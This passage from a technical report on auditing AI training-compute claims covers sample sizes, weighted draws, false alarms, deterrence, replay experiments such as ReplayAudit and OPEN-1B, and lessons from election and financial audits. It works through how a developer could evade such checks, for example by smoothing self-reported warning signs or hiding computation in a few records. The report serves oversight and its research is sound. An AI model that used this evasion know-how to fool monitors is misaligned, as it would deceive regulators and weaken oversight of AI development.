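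Developers that report totals close to the threshold need more checking. A developer that reported 9.9 × 10^25 operations would need to falsify only 102 records under the same twofold limit, so the verifier would have to open 288. If it reported 5 × 10^25, it would have to falsify every record, and a single opening would expose it. A regulator could save a lot of effort by basing the sample size on the reported total.

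Making the records smaller also helps. If the developer divided the same run into 100,000 records, it could hide only a tenth as much in each and would need 11,112 bad ones. The verifier would still need to open 26 records, but each would take a tenth of the computing to replay and would reveal a tenth as much of the run. Smaller records require more storage, because each needs its own starting checkpoint. At one terabyte each, the checkpoints would fill 100 petabytes instead of ten.

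### Records of different sizes

Records in real logs probably differ in size, and a uniform random sample works badly if a few are very large. *On Auditing Elections When Precincts Have Different Sizes*, by Aslam, Popa and Rivest, gives the example of a 2004 congressional race in Ohio, where the largest of the 640 precincts had more than 12 times as many votes as the smallest. Assuming a 1 per cent margin and precincts of equal size, a sample of 93 would be enough for a 92 per cent chance of detecting fraud that changed the result. With the real precinct sizes, a uniform sample of 93 gives only a 67 per cent chance, because all the fraud could fit into the seven largest precincts. A uniform sample would have to include 193 precincts to reach 92 per cent.

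Their remedy is to select large precincts more often. In one version, each draw picks a precinct with probability proportional to its error bound, which is the most that a cheat could have changed there. If E is the sum of all the bounds and M is the total error that would change the result, any set of corrupted precincts large enough to matter has at least an M/E chance of being hit by each draw. The number of draws needed is therefore:

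```
t = ln α / ln(1 − M/E)

for the developer's log, with E = 9 × 10^25 and M = 10^25:
t = ln 0.05 / ln(8/9) = 25.4, rounded up to 26
```

The answer is again 26 draws, however much the records differ in size. Suppose 100 of the 10,000 records contain half of all the reported operations. The developer could hide 10^25 operations by falsifying just 23 of these large records. A uniform sample would need 1,220 openings to have a 95 per cent chance of including a falsified record, compared with 26 weighted draws. Large records take longer to replay, so weighting reduces the computing needed by less than it reduces the number of openings, but still by about half.

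Financial auditors use a similar method called monetary unit sampling. Every dollar in the accounts has the same chance of selection, so a $10,000 invoice is ten times as likely to be picked as a $1,000 one. The method works well against overstatement, because inflating an invoice makes the auditor more likely to pick it, but badly against understatement. AccountingTools' *Monetary unit sampling definition* warns that the method will probably not select small recorded amounts, and an unrecorded item cannot be selected.

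Weighting records by reported operations would favour a developer that wants to stay below a compute threshold, because it has a motive to understate them. If it hid the extra work in a record that listed only 9 × 10^19 operations, a hundredth of the usual number, each draw would be about 100 times less likely to pick that record than a uniform draw. The verifier should instead weight each record by the most operations it could contain. A record that lists 1,000 chips for five hours should get the weight of 1,000 chips running at full speed for five hours, however few operations the developer reports. Weighting by reported size is better suited to claims that a developer would want to exaggerate, such as how much computing it used for safety training.

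### Checks that miss bad records

The figures so far assume that a bad record always fails the check when the developer opens it. Suppose 1 per cent of records are bad and the check catches only half of the bad ones opened. Each opening then has a 0.5 per cent chance of exposing a bad record, and the sample needed for a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one rises from 294 to 589.

Doubling the sample works only if there are enough bad records. If there is just one and the check catches it half the time, opening the entire log still gives only a 50 per cent chance of detection. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, the American audit regulator, calls this kind of problem nonsampling risk. According to its standard *AS 2315*, an auditor can apply a procedure to every transaction and still miss a misstatement.

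The calculation also assumes that the check misses each bad record independently. That may be reasonable for accidental faults, but a developer trying to cheat can look for a method the check can't detect. If it finds one, the check misses every bad record, and opening more records doesn't help. A check that catches half of all known cheating methods could therefore have no chance of catching that developer, and the verifier couldn't tell this from the results.

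### False alarms and allowed failures

A check can also fail honest records, for example because two chips round numbers differently during a replay. If the check wrongly fails just 0.1 per cent of honest records, an honest developer that opens 299 of them still has a 26 per cent chance of at least one failure (1 − 0.999^299). A verifier that treated any failure as proof of cheating would wrongly accuse about a quarter of such developers.

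Vets have the same difficulty when they try to show that a herd is free of a disease using a test that sometimes gives false positives. *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research* describes a method by Cameron and Baldock that gives both the number of animals to test and the largest number of positives that still supports the claim. A verifier can likewise allow a few failures and open more records to compensate. The table is for a very long log and a check that catches every bad record. In each row, a developer with 1 per cent bad records has at least a 95 per cent chance of failing.

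| Failures allowed | Openings needed | Chance that an honest developer fails |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 26% |
| 1 | 473 | 8.2% |
| 2 | 628 | 2.6% |
| 3 | 773 | 0.8% |

Allowing two failures roughly doubles the sample and cuts false accusations to a tenth. But missed records and false alarms make each other worse. If the check also missed half of the bad records, the verifier would need to open about 1,260 records with two failures allowed. The larger sample would produce more false alarms, so an honest developer would fail about 13 per cent of the time.

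Setting the right allowance requires knowing the false-alarm rate. *Verifying Elimination Programs with a Special Emphasis on Cysticercosis Endpoints*, a paper about tapeworm disease, calculates the allowance for surveys of 500 subjects that aim to show that fewer than 1 per cent are infected. The survey can accept at most seven positives with the test for pigs, and 14 with a test for people that gives more false positives. If officials overestimate the false-positive rate, they will set the limit too high and may declare an infected region free of disease. A developer would benefit from a limit that is too high, and so would have a reason to exaggerate how often honest replays fail. The verifier should therefore measure the rate itself, on training runs that it knows to be honest.

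Allowing some failures is also dangerous when one record can hide all the omitted computation, because that record's failure could fall within the allowance. In that case, the verifier should investigate each failure. A second replay on other hardware will often clear a record that failed because of harmless rounding differences, but a record that leaves out 10^25 operations will keep failing.

### When a small sample deters cheating

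A verifier may not need a 95 per cent chance of detection if the penalty is large enough. Karamuk and colleagues consider a developer that gains G if it cheats and gets away with it, and loses R if the verifier catches it. With detection probability p:

```
expected result of cheating:    (1 − p) × G − p × R
honesty is at least as good if  p × R ≥ (1 − p) × G
which means                     p ≥ G / (G + R)
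```

If the probability of detection, p, is 0.95, a penalty of about a nineteenth of the gain is enough to deter cheating. If p is 0.05, as with one bad record and 500 openings, the penalty has to be 19 times the gain. *ReplayAudit* applies the same reasoning to ten openings from a 200-step run. The penalty must exceed 19 times the gain if one step would fail the check, 3.38 times if five would, and 1.45 times if ten would.

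These ratios assume that the developer is risk-neutral (it cares only about the average result) and knows roughly how likely detection is. They also assume that somebody can enforce the penalty. *ReplayAudit* assumes a single decision to cheat, and its experiments didn't measure whether anyone was deterred.

The assumption that the developer gains nothing if caught may not hold. A company may have sold access to its model for months before the audit, and it might keep that money. If it does, the condition becomes p × R ≥ G. At 5 per cent detection, the required penalty rises only from 19 to 20 times the gain. At 95 per cent, it rises twentyfold, from about a nineteenth of the gain to slightly more than the whole gain.

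*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) proposes a scheme for auditing companies that fine-tune models for clients, which relies on lost reputation rather than fines. In its example, 100 of 1,000 blocks of computation are bad, and a client who checks ten has about a 65 per cent chance of finding at least one bad block. The paper argues that this is a powerful deterrent because a single detection would destroy trust permanently. That is believable for a company whose clients can easily go elsewhere, but less so for a government hiding a training run from a rival that probably didn't trust it much to begin with.

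### What repeated audits reveal

Repeated audits of the same log reveal more and more of the developer's confidential records. If each audit independently opens a share q of the records, r audits open a share of 1 − (1 − q)^r. Ten audits of 5 per cent therefore open about 40 per cent of the log, as stated earlier, and not 50 per cent, because later samples include some records that are already open. Fourteen such audits open more than half of the log.

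A replay can reveal more than the selected records. In the cost model of *ReplayAudit*, the developer saves a checkpoint only every five steps, so checking ten selected steps out of 200 means replaying about 28 steps in total. The auditor therefore sees about 14 per cent of the run from a 5 per cent sample. This doesn't happen in the running example, because each record contains its own starting checkpoint.

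If a single record could hide all the extra operations, the developer can't have both confidentiality and a convincing audit. The chance of catching one bad record equals the share of the log opened, so ten 5 per cent samples have only a 40 per cent chance of catching it but reveal 40 per cent of the records. If outside evidence about the chips shows that no record can contain more than twice the operations it lists, each audit needs only 26 openings, and ten audits would reveal about 2.6 per cent of the records.

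## Experiments on replaying parts of training runs

The sample sizes given so far are based on the assumption that a verifier who replays a bad record will notice that it is bad. Researchers have been building replay checks since 2019. Recent ones give a fairly good idea of what replay can catch, what resources it requires, and how much the results depend on which steps the verifier picks.

### Random steps and large updates

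*VeriML* (2019; journal version 2021) is a scheme for a client who pays a company to train a model. The company saves intermediate states during training. Afterward, the client picks a few training steps at random, and the company must prove cryptographically that it computed each one correctly. If every proof passes, a blockchain contract swaps the payment for the model.

*Proof-of-Learning* (2021) uses replay instead of proofs. In every epoch, its verifier sorts the weight updates by size and replays the largest few, up to a fixed budget, rather than choosing at random. Honest training mostly makes small updates, so a log faked with little computation should be easiest to expose at its largest updates. But the developer can predict which updates the verifier will check, as with Berghoff's similar rule. Later studies, which Choi and colleagues cite, showed that this scheme could accept false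 records.

*Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (2024) goes back to random choice. The verifier uses its own secret randomness to pick stages of the run, checks the opened weights against hashes that the developer sent earlier, and replays the stages. If hardly anyone cheats, a verifier can save money by reporting a pass without doing this work. To discourage this, the scheme allows harmless deviations in the training run and pays the verifier for each one it finds.

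### A cheap test for every segment

Selection matters less if the verifier can test everything. Choi and colleagues propose a test that takes little enough compute to run on every segment of training, so the verifier can reserve replays, which take more compute, for segments that look suspicious.

A network usually does better on a piece of data just after training on it, and the advantage then fades. Choi and colleagues measure this memorization as the network's average loss (its error) on held-out data, which it never trained on, minus its loss on that piece. In experiments on GPT-2 and the Pythia models, which are small language models, memorization was on average highest at the first checkpoint after the segment containing the data.

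To test a segment, the verifier measures how much the memorization of each held-out text changed over that segment, and notes the value that 10 per cent of those texts fall below. If the developer really trained on all the texts it listed, far fewer than 10 per cent of them should fall below the same value. Texts that it skipped should behave like held-out ones. Suppose that 2 per cent of the listed texts fall below:

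```
share of listed texts below the line  ≥  share skipped × 10%
2%                                    ≥  share skipped × 10%
share skipped                         ≤  20%
```

The verifier needs only a small random part of each segment's data for this. Choi and colleagues report that their methods can use as little as 1.3 per cent of the computing used for the original run. In the running example, that is about as much computing as replaying 130 of the 10,000 records.

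They also have the developer commit in advance to the random seed that sets the starting weights and the data order, so that the developer can't later choose either one to fit a false account.

Choi and colleagues don't claim that their methods are provably secure, and they expect a verifier to miss a false dataset that differs from the real one in only a few items. The memorization test also isn't enough by itself to enforce a compute threshold. It detects listed data that the developer didn't use, but a developer just over the threshold has an incentive to leave data it did use off the list. The verifier still needs replay to catch those omissions.

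### A sealed run with three planted faults

*ReplayAudit* is probably the most complete test so far of committing to training records first, then sampling some of them and replaying those parts of the run. In this test, a company fine-tunes a model for a client, adapting a finished model with some further training, and an auditor checks the work. Each record includes the loss and the size of the weight update, which serve as warning signs.

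After the last step, the company commits to all the records in the log before a random draw decides which steps the auditor will check.

For each selected step, the auditor replays training from the last checkpoint up to that step and compares the weights, optimizer state, loss and update size with the records. The auditor can't skip the steps in between, because an earlier version of the software that skipped them accepted two forged records that the current version rejects.

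The main experiment trained Qwen2.5-7B, a language model with about seven billion weights, for 100 steps, with a checkpoint every five. The experimenters planted three faults: a false loss at step 19, a false update size at step 35, and a skipped update at step 51, where the company did the calculations but left the weights unchanged. After the seal, the random draw selected steps 1, 5, 6, 7, 10, 11, 34, 35, 51 and 74.

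The auditor worked through these in order and accepted the first seven. At step 35, the company had reported an update of size zero, but the replay gave about 0.085, so the auditor rejected the run and stopped before reaching step 51. In separate targeted checks, the auditor rejected steps 19 and 51 and accepted an honest step. The random audit replayed 34 steps and took about 145 seconds, compared with 363 seconds for the training.

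A single draw can't establish a detection rate. A uniform draw of ten steps out of 100 would include at least one of the three faulty ones only about 27 per cent of the time, although replaying the lead-up to each selected step raises the chance of catching one. The run does show that sealing, drawing and replaying work together on a model of useful size.

The experimenters replayed 2,100 training steps on three models with 7 to 14 billion weights, and every step matched its record to the last bit. When replays are this exact, an auditor doesn't have to accept small differences, so a developer can't hide extra work in them.

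### Warning signs compared with a uniform draw

*ReplayAudit* scores each step by how far its update size and its change in loss are from the typical values for the run. It treats the 15 per cent of steps with the highest scores as suspicious. It picks about four-fifths of the steps to check at random from this group, and the rest at random from all steps not yet picked.

To compare this with a uniform draw, the experimenters trained a smaller model, with 1.5 billion weights, for 100 steps. In some runs they altered five or ten steps by quadrupling the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights. In another they skipped five updates. They worked out how many checks each method needed for a 90 per cent chance of selecting at least one faulty step. They then timed audits of that size on an honest run, so that no audit would end early by finding a fault.

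| Planted fault | Faulty steps in the suspicious group | Checks needed: uniform | Checks needed: warning signs | Median time: uniform | Median time: warning signs | Change in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five altered learning rates | 2 of 5 | 37 | 12 | 265 s | 135 s | −49% |
| Ten altered learning rates | 5 of 10 | 20 | 6 | 189 s | 63 s | −67% |
| Five skipped updates | 0 of 5 | 37 | 46 | 265 s | 365 s | +38% |

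A quadrupled learning rate tends to produce an unusually large update, so it stands out. In the top row, ten of the 12 checks go to the 15 suspicious steps, two of which are faulty. The chance that these ten checks miss both faulty steps is 5/15 × 4/14, or about 9.5 per cent. The other two checks lower the overall chance of a miss to 8.5 per cent.

None of the five skipped updates were in the suspicious group, so the auditor checks all 15 suspicious steps without finding one and then needs to check another 31 of the remaining 85. A skipped update is zero, but honest updates probably became small too, because the learning rate in these runs declined towards the end. The larger model gave a similar result. Over three runs of 200 steps, the suspicious group contained nine of 15 altered learning rates but only one of 15 skipped updates, fewer than expected by chance.

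The savings in the table depend on knowledge that no real auditor would have. The experimenters worked out that 12 checks were enough by using labels that showed how many steps were faulty and how many of those were in the suspicious group. Suppose an auditor chose 12 checks because it expected altered learning rates, but the company had instead skipped five updates. The warning-sign method would then select a faulty step about 11 per cent of the time, compared with 48 per cent for a uniform draw of 12.

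The company also reports the warning signs itself. When the experimenters replaced the values reported at the faulty steps with smoother ones, the suspicious group contained no faulty steps, and the method needed 92 checks, compared with 74 for a uniform draw. A replay would expose a smoothed value, but only if the auditor happened to replay that step. It seems safer to make the uniform sample large enough to be sufficient on its own, and to treat checks based on warning signs as extras.

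None of these audits would have made much sense for such a short run. When the auditor checked all 100 steps, it replayed 395 steps in total, because it checked each one separately and repeated many of the steps leading up to it. At that rate, 37 uniform checks would replay about 146 steps, more than the 100 needed to redo the whole run once. Sampling saves work only on longer runs, which need hardly any more checks if the share of faulty steps is the same.

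### What the audit costs and leaves out

Exact replay requires the company to train with slower, repeatable arithmetic. Training a model with 7 billion weights took 13.4 per cent longer with texts of 512 tokens (fragments of words) each, 25.9 per cent longer at 1,024 tokens and 49.9 per cent longer at 2,048. Hashing and saving checkpoints accounted for less than one percentage point of the increase. The rest of the slowdown affects every training step, even if nobody ever audits the run.

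The auditor also needs the same type of chip and the same software as the company, and it sees the checkpoints and data batches that it replays. In the main experiment, the auditor drew the sample with its own random number generator after the records were sealed, so outsiders would have to trust that draw. In a separate test with a tiny two-layer model, the experimenters used the public randomness beacon drand to draw the sample. This selected steps 6, 7 and 13 out of 20, and the auditor rejected step 7, which the experimenters had fabricated.

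The records have to cover every input that matters. When the experimenters left the hash of the training settings out of the records, a company could swap the original model for another unnoticed. When they left out the batches, it could use unregistered data.

All of these runs were small. The longest one the experimenters replayed was 300 steps, and they used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights unchanged. One of their checkpoints took up about 60 megabytes, whereas Shavit estimated that a single checkpoint of a large run would take up terabytes. Nobody has yet reported an audit of this kind on the training of a frontier model.

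### Getting the same result on different chips

Two chips can get different answers for the same sum because they round the result of each addition. If a chip keeps three significant digits, (1,000 + 4) + 4 gives 1,000, since each 4 is lost in rounding, but 1,000 + (4 + 4) gives 1,010. Chips add millions of numbers in parallel, and different chip models group them differently. A setting that makes one machine's results repeatable doesn't ensure that another machine will produce the same results.

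In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) trained a language model so that people with other hardware can replay any step and get the same bits. Their software, RepOps, adds numbers in one fixed order on every chip. It also makes all chips round numbers and handle those very close to zero in the same way, and it calculates each random number directly from the seed and its position in the sequence. The order of the training data doesn't depend on the number of chips, so one machine can repeat the whole cluster's work in sequence.

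Donaghy and colleagues trained the 1.6-billion-weight model for 80,957 steps on 48 H100 chips, which took about a month. They published all the training data, a checkpoint every 100 steps and hashes for the individual steps. The run stopped and restarted several times, and they used the hashes of repeated steps to check each restart.

This kind of repeatability slows training. On the same 48 chips, ordinary optimised software was about five times as fast, and nearly seven times as fast when the repeatable run also hashed every step. Partly because of this slowdown, they used 400 billion tokens, a tenth of what a comparable open model had used. Their model averaged 25.4 on a set of benchmarks, compared with 31.9 for the other model.

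*ReplayAudit* slowed training far less, presumably largely because its auditor uses the same type of chip as the developer. A regulator that can buy those chips has little reason to demand a fivefold slowdown, though two governments that don't trust each other's hardware might have more reason to.

Donaghy and colleagues give no replay times, but their other figures allow an estimate. A typical step took 28 seconds on 48 H100s, so it would take about 22 minutes on one. With checkpoints 100 steps apart, an auditor who picked a step at random would have to replay about 50 steps on average to reach and check it, which would take roughly 19 hours on one H100.

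Donaghy and colleagues want volunteers to divide up the steps and check every one, because a sample would probably miss the few pieces of data that can be enough to plant a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave. If the volunteers picked steps at random, they would need about 960,000 checks to cover the run, almost 12 for every step, so somebody has to assign the steps. Once every step is checked, it no longer matters who assigns them, but outsiders would need to trust that the volunteers really did the replays. Donaghy and colleagues report no outside audits so far.

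They also write that the whole run ends in a single hash that "definitively proves" how the model was trained. That is too strong, because a hash proves nothing about training until people have done the replays. *Auditability Is Not One Property* (2026) makes a more careful claim about reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from the results of its own actions. It links the records in an audit log by hash and replays how the environment responded to the system. A passing replay shows that nobody changed the log afterwards and that the recorded environment reproduces it, but not that the claimed training procedure produced the log.

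In the same experiments, an early version of the log hashed a counter and a label that had no effect on training, so two runs that had learned in exactly the same way produced different hashes. An honest developer could fail an audit because of such a mismatch, so what the log hashes should also be settled before the draw.

### Finding the first disagreement

Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025), in *Verde*, used an earlier version of RepOps to check outsourced training without drawing a sample. The client gives the same job to two companies. If they return the same model, the client accepts it. If they don't, a referee finds out which of them is wrong:

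1. Both companies send the hashes of their checkpoints, and the referee finds the first interval in which the hashes diverge.
2. The companies redo that interval with more closely spaced checkpoints, and repeat this until they have narrowed the dispute to one training step.
3. They send the hashes of the individual operations within that step, and the referee finds the first one that differs.
4. If they disagree only about the result of that operation, which might be one matrix multiplication, the referee computes it.

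With 20 checkpoints at each level, the companies redo less than 6 per cent of the run. The client gets the right model as long as one company is honest, because the referee can trace any disagreement to the fault. However, somebody has to do the whole job twice. That may be acceptable for fine-tuning, but nobody will repeat a run of 9 × 10^25 operations for an audit.

The procedure for settling disputes could still help with a sampled audit. If the replay of record 512 fails, the developer will probably blame the verifier's hardware. If the arithmetic is repeatable, the two sides could look for the first operation where their results differ and ask a third party to compute it.

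RepOps added less overhead in these tests than in *OPEN-1B*, though the tests covered only single chips. Training a language model with a billion weights took 67 per cent longer with RepOps on an A100, a data-centre chip, and 374 per cent longer on the much weaker T4. Gensyn, which develops RepOps, contributed to both papers and keeps the library proprietary, which a suspicious verifier may object to.

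There are other ways to make replays match. Arun and colleagues describe a 2024 method by Srivastava, Arora and Boneh in which the trainer calculates with extra digits and records how it rounded the doubtful cases. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long, and each training step of a model with 1.5 billion weights produced 18 megabytes of rounding records. *ReplayAudit* mentions Hawkeye (2026), which exactly reproduces the matrix multiplications of Nvidia chips on an ordinary processor. If it can be extended to whole training steps, the developer could train at full speed and the verifier would do the extra computation.

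### Proving every step

A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer convince a verifier that it carried out a computation correctly without revealing the data or weights. If the developer proved every step in its log, nobody would have to choose a sample or open any records.

The obstacle is the amount of computation needed to make the proofs. Arun and colleagues put it in 2025 at no less than 10,000 times the computation being proved, and cite about 15 minutes to prove a single training step of a small network. At 10,000 times, proving all 10,000 records in the running example would take at least 9 × 10^29 operations.

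Proofs of fine-tuning are much closer to being practical. *ReplayAudit* cites a reported 122 to 249 seconds per step for VeriLoRA (2026), a proof system for LoRA fine-tuning. Proving a run of 300 steps one after another would take 10 to 21 hours, which a client with sensitive data might accept. Replaying a step of the 7-billion-weight model took about 3.5 seconds, but the two systems did different work, so the comparison is only rough. *ReplayAudit* also uses a figure of about 273 chip-seconds per step from a small pilot, which completed only 15 of the 17 parts of the proof, so a full proof would presumably take more chip time.

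Like replays, proofs don't show that the log is complete. The developer also has to prove that it used the committed data and settings, since a proof of correct arithmetic is no use if the data was wrong.

Developers can also combine proofs with sampling, as *VeriML* does. *ReplayAudit* describes two systems from 2026 that apply the idea to inference, which means running a finished model to get answers. In Lim and Yong's *Seal, Then Sample*, the provider commits to intermediate results at several points in the model before the challenge, and then proves only the selected parts. NanoZK proves each layer of the model separately and uses an estimate of the layers' importance to decide which ones to audit, but the full guarantee requires a proof for every layer. Training is harder to check this way because each step depends on the weights and optimizer state that all the earlier steps produced.

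A sampled proof can miss a bad step just as a sampled replay can, but it keeps the selected records secret. For a large training run, even a sampled proof takes too much computation. Given how much computation proofs required in 2025, proving the 26 records in the running example's smallest sample would take about 2.3 × 10^27 operations, 26 times as many as the developer reported for the entire run.

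## How audits in other fields select what to check

Researchers have tried most of the methods described so far only on small models, if at all, but auditors in other fields have been choosing records to check for decades. Their experience shows what can go wrong when the party under audit writes the list of records, and whether an experienced inspector does better than random selection.

| What the audit checks | Who lists the items | Who chooses from the list | How omissions come to light |
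|---|---|---|---|
| Election results | Election officials | A public dice roll | Comparison with the number of people who voted |
| Company accounts | The company | The auditor | Documents from outside the ledger |
| Stored files | The file's owner or the storage provider | The owner, or a public beacon | Rarely an issue, since providers want payment for everything they store |
| Factory pollution in Gujarat | The regulator | The regulator's judgement, or chance | Inspectors can cite plants that lack a permit |
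| Nuclear material | The state | International inspectors | Visits, environmental samples and satellite images |

### Ballots and dice

Where voters use paper ballots, officials can check the machines' totals by counting some of the ballots by hand. They first prepare a ballot manifest, which lists the batches of ballots and the number in each, and then select from it at random.

Colorado began auditing its elections this way statewide in 2017, and its procedure follows nearly the same order as a commitment protocol. Each county sends the state its ballot manifest and its machines' record of every ballot, with a hash of that record. Officials then roll ten-sided dice in public to produce a 20-digit number, which a program uses to choose the ballots to check.

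*A “Sum of Square Roots” (SSR) Pseudorandom Sampling Method For Election Audits* (Rivest, 2008) describes a similar method for choosing whole precincts. Fifteen dice rolls give a 15-digit seed. A formula combines the seed with each precinct's number to give a value between 0 and 1, and anyone who saw the dice can repeat the calculation. For a 5 per cent audit, officials check every precinct whose value is 0.05 or less.

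Dice appeal to election observers because selection software is hard to inspect. But Cordero (2006), in *Election Audits*, reports that some officials feared dice would be associated with gambling, while others embraced them. Concerns about perception also led to technically better methods being rejected for simpler ones. The same could happen in a treaty on AI, since a diplomat can follow a dice roll more easily than a threshold signature. However, a dice roll convinces only people who can watch it or who trust those who did.

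Unlike a training record, a paper ballot has no hash, so it has to be protected by seals, locked rooms and witnesses. Officials should count the selected ballots soon after the draw, while the same observers can watch them open the boxes. Otherwise, someone with access to the storeroom could replace those ballots. A delay does much less harm once a developer has committed to its training records.

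### Counting until the evidence is strong enough

In a risk-limiting election audit, the number of ballots checked depends on what the sample shows. Lindeman and Stark (2012), in *A Gentle Introduction to Risk-Limiting Audits*, describe the audit as a recount that stops once the sample gives strong evidence that a full hand count would confirm the outcome. If the evidence never becomes strong enough, officials count every ballot. The online guide *Auditing Elections* defines the risk limit as the largest chance that the audit will fail to correct a wrong outcome.

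One simple version works like a betting game. Suppose the machines gave the winner 60 per cent of the votes in a two-candidate race, and the risk limit is 5 per cent. The officials start with a score of 1 and draw ballots at random:

```
ballot for the reported winner:   multiply the score by 0.60 / 0.50 = 1.2
ballot for the reported loser:    multiply the score by 0.40 / 0.50 = 0.8
stop when the score reaches:      1 / 0.05 = 20
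```

If the true result was a tie, both kinds of ballot are equally likely. The average of 1.2 and 0.8 is 1, so the score does not rise on average. Such a score, starting at 1, has at most a one in twenty chance of ever reaching 20. If the reported winner actually lost, the chance is even lower.

If the winner did get 60 per cent of the vote, ten ballots will on average include six for the winner and multiply the score by about 1.22. The audit will then typically take about 150 ballots, however many people voted. If the winner got 51 per cent, it will take about 15,000.

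The margin was even smaller in Georgia's 2020 presidential election, where Joe Biden led by about a quarter of a percentage point. To audit the result with the method above, officials would have had to draw roughly a million ballots from boxes all over the state. They instead counted all five million or so by hand, and the hand count gave Biden a lead of 12,284 votes. During the audit, four counties found a total of nearly 6,000 ballots that their original counts had left out. Floyd County had failed to scan about 2,600 ballots, and the other three counties had failed to upload memory cards. The missing votes reduced Biden's lead but didn't change the winner.

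A verifier of training records could also use a growing sample. The beacon's value would determine a random order for all 10,000 records, and the verifier would work down the list, opening more only if an early record failed. This would limit how much an honest developer has to reveal. The parties would have to agree on the stopping rule beforehand, because otherwise the verifier could choose to end the audit just after a run of good results or just after a bad one. A growing sample also gives a dishonest developer extra chances to pass, which the parties would need to allow for.

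Such audits can be difficult to run. Hall, Miratrix and colleagues (2009) worked with election officials in Marin, Yolo and Santa Cruz counties on pilot audits of four contests. In *Implementing Risk-Limiting Audits in California*, they concluded that the methods available at the time were too complex for routine large-scale use. One difficulty was getting usable data out of commercial election software. AI developers' logs could easily present the same problem, since each company has its own software and no regulator has yet set a common format.

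### Checking that the ballots are all there

The risk limit applies only to the paper that officials have. *Auditing Elections* defines a wrong outcome as one that a full hand count of the paper trail would contradict. If someone removed ballots before the audit, a perfect hand count of the rest could confirm the wrong winner.

Election specialists use a compliance audit, separate from the risk-limiting audit, to test whether the paper ballots can be trusted (Appel and Stark, 2020). Officials check the seals and the records of who handled the ballots, and compare the number of ballots with the number of people who voted. Philip Stark, who invented risk-limiting audits, has argued that Georgia's hand count was not a real risk-limiting audit, partly because the state hadn't established that its paper trail was trustworthy.

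In 2004, Carteret County, North Carolina, permanently lost more than 4,000 electronic votes because of a programming error, which cast doubt on the outcome of a statewide contest. No sample of the surviving votes could have shown how the people whose votes were lost had voted. Comparing the surviving votes with the list of people who voted would at least show that some votes were missing.

The list of voters is useful because people compile it separately from the vote-counting machines. The developer in the running example has no equivalent list unless someone else independently records how its chips are used over time.

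### Auditing a company's own ledger

Financial auditing is closer to auditing an AI developer, because the company being audited writes the ledger that the auditor samples from. The auditor chooses which items to check. Under the PCAOB's AS 2315, the sample should be representative, and every item should have an opportunity to be selected.

The standard doesn't require random numbers, however. When testing account balances, an auditor may also select items "haphazardly", meaning without any deliberate pattern. The standard accepts non-statistical as well as statistical sampling, provided the auditor applies it properly. The UK's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council, warns in its *Thematic review* (2023) that different approaches can produce samples that differ significantly in size, make-up and how well they represent the whole.

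Haphazard selection would be a poor way to choose which training records to check. Nobody can repeat the selection later, and an auditor who thinks they are picking without a pattern may still avoid records that look tedious to check. A developer that has watched the same auditor for several years might learn to predict the picks.

In an example from AS 2315, an auditor is testing a control, such as a rule that a manager must approve each payment, and will tolerate failures in up to 5 per cent of cases. If a sample of 60 contains no failures, the auditor may accept the control. If it contains two or more, the auditor may conclude that the risk of the true failure rate being above 5 per cent is too high.

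The arithmetic is the same as for training records. If 5 per cent of items were bad, 60 random picks would miss them all about 4.6 per cent of the time. But 5 per cent of the developer's log is 500 records, and the developer needs only 124 bad ones if it hides nine times what it lists in each. A sample of 60 would miss them all about 47 per cent of the time. A verifier that copied the auditors' sample size without checking what that size was designed to detect would get much less assurance than it expected.

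The standard also combines judgement with sampling. The auditor should individually examine any item that is too risky to leave to chance, such as one that could by itself contain an unacceptable error, and then sample from the rest. This would help with training records if only a few could hide a lot of computing. Suppose outside evidence showed that just 20 of the 10,000 records could each conceal 10^25 operations, perhaps because they cover restarts during which the chips were unobserved. The verifier could replay all 20 and draw a small random sample from the other 9,980, instead of opening nearly the whole log.

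### Items the auditor can't examine

AS 2315 has two rules for when a company can't produce the documents for an item the auditor selected, and which one applies depends on what the auditor is testing.

If an item is unavailable in a test of controls, the auditor should consider why and ordinarily count it as a failure. NoCherry's rule on refused openings is a stricter version of this.

When items are missing from a test of an account balance, the auditor considers whether the conclusion would still hold if those items were wrong. If it would, the auditor doesn't need to examine them. If it wouldn't, the auditor should look for other evidence. In both cases the auditor must consider why the items are missing, and for account balances the standard specifically mentions the risk of fraud and the integrity of management.

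The second rule suggests a fair way to treat a developer that loses one file. Suppose the parties agree to tolerate two failures. If one record is missing and every opened record passes, the developer would pass even if the missing record were bad, so the verifier can accept the result. If two opened records have failed, the missing one decides the outcome, so the developer has to find other evidence or fail. A missing record doesn't increase the number of failures allowed, so a developer gains nothing by withholding a record that would have failed.

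### Looking for items that aren't in the ledger

AS 2315 states that an auditor can't find omitted items by sampling recorded ones. The auditor should sample from a source that includes the omitted items. To find purchases missing from a company's recorded debts, the auditor can check what the company's later payments were for. To find missing sales, the auditor can start with shipping documents and check whether each shipment appears in the sales ledger.

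A verifier of training could likewise start with chip-use logs, electricity readings or checkpoints on the developer's disks, and ask for the matching training record. Shavit's plan starts this way, with hashes read from chips. The method is only as reliable as the source it starts from, since a company that ships goods secretly may also fail to keep the shipping papers. Goods usually pass through a haulier and a customer who keep their own records, but a training run inside a developer's own data centre may leave no record with anyone else.

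(The PCAOB has adopted an amendment to one paragraph of the standard, on errors unrelated to sampling, which takes effect on 15 December 2026. The paragraphs on selection, missing documents and omitted items are not part of that change.)

### Files on somebody else's disk

A customer who stores a large file with another company may want to check that the company still has all of it, but downloading the whole file would be slow and expensive. In *Provable Data Possession at Untrusted Stores* (2007), Ateniese and colleagues proposed a way for the customer to test random blocks without keeping a copy of the file.

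Before uploading the file, the customer divides it into blocks and attaches a tag to each one, using a secret key. Later, the customer asks about a random set of blocks, and the company has to combine those blocks and their tags into a short answer. A simplified version, which is close to a later scheme by Shacham and Waters, works like this:

```
secret key:              a = 3, plus a secret number for each block
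block 3:                 value 5, secret number 1,  tag = 3×5 + 1 = 16
block 8:                 value 2, secret number 6,  tag = 3×2 + 6 = 12

customer's challenge:    blocks 3 and 8, with random multipliers 4 and 7
company returns:         4×5 + 7×2   = 34     (blocks)
                         4×16 + 7×12 = 148    (tags)

customer checks:         3×34 + 4×1 + 7×6 = 148
```

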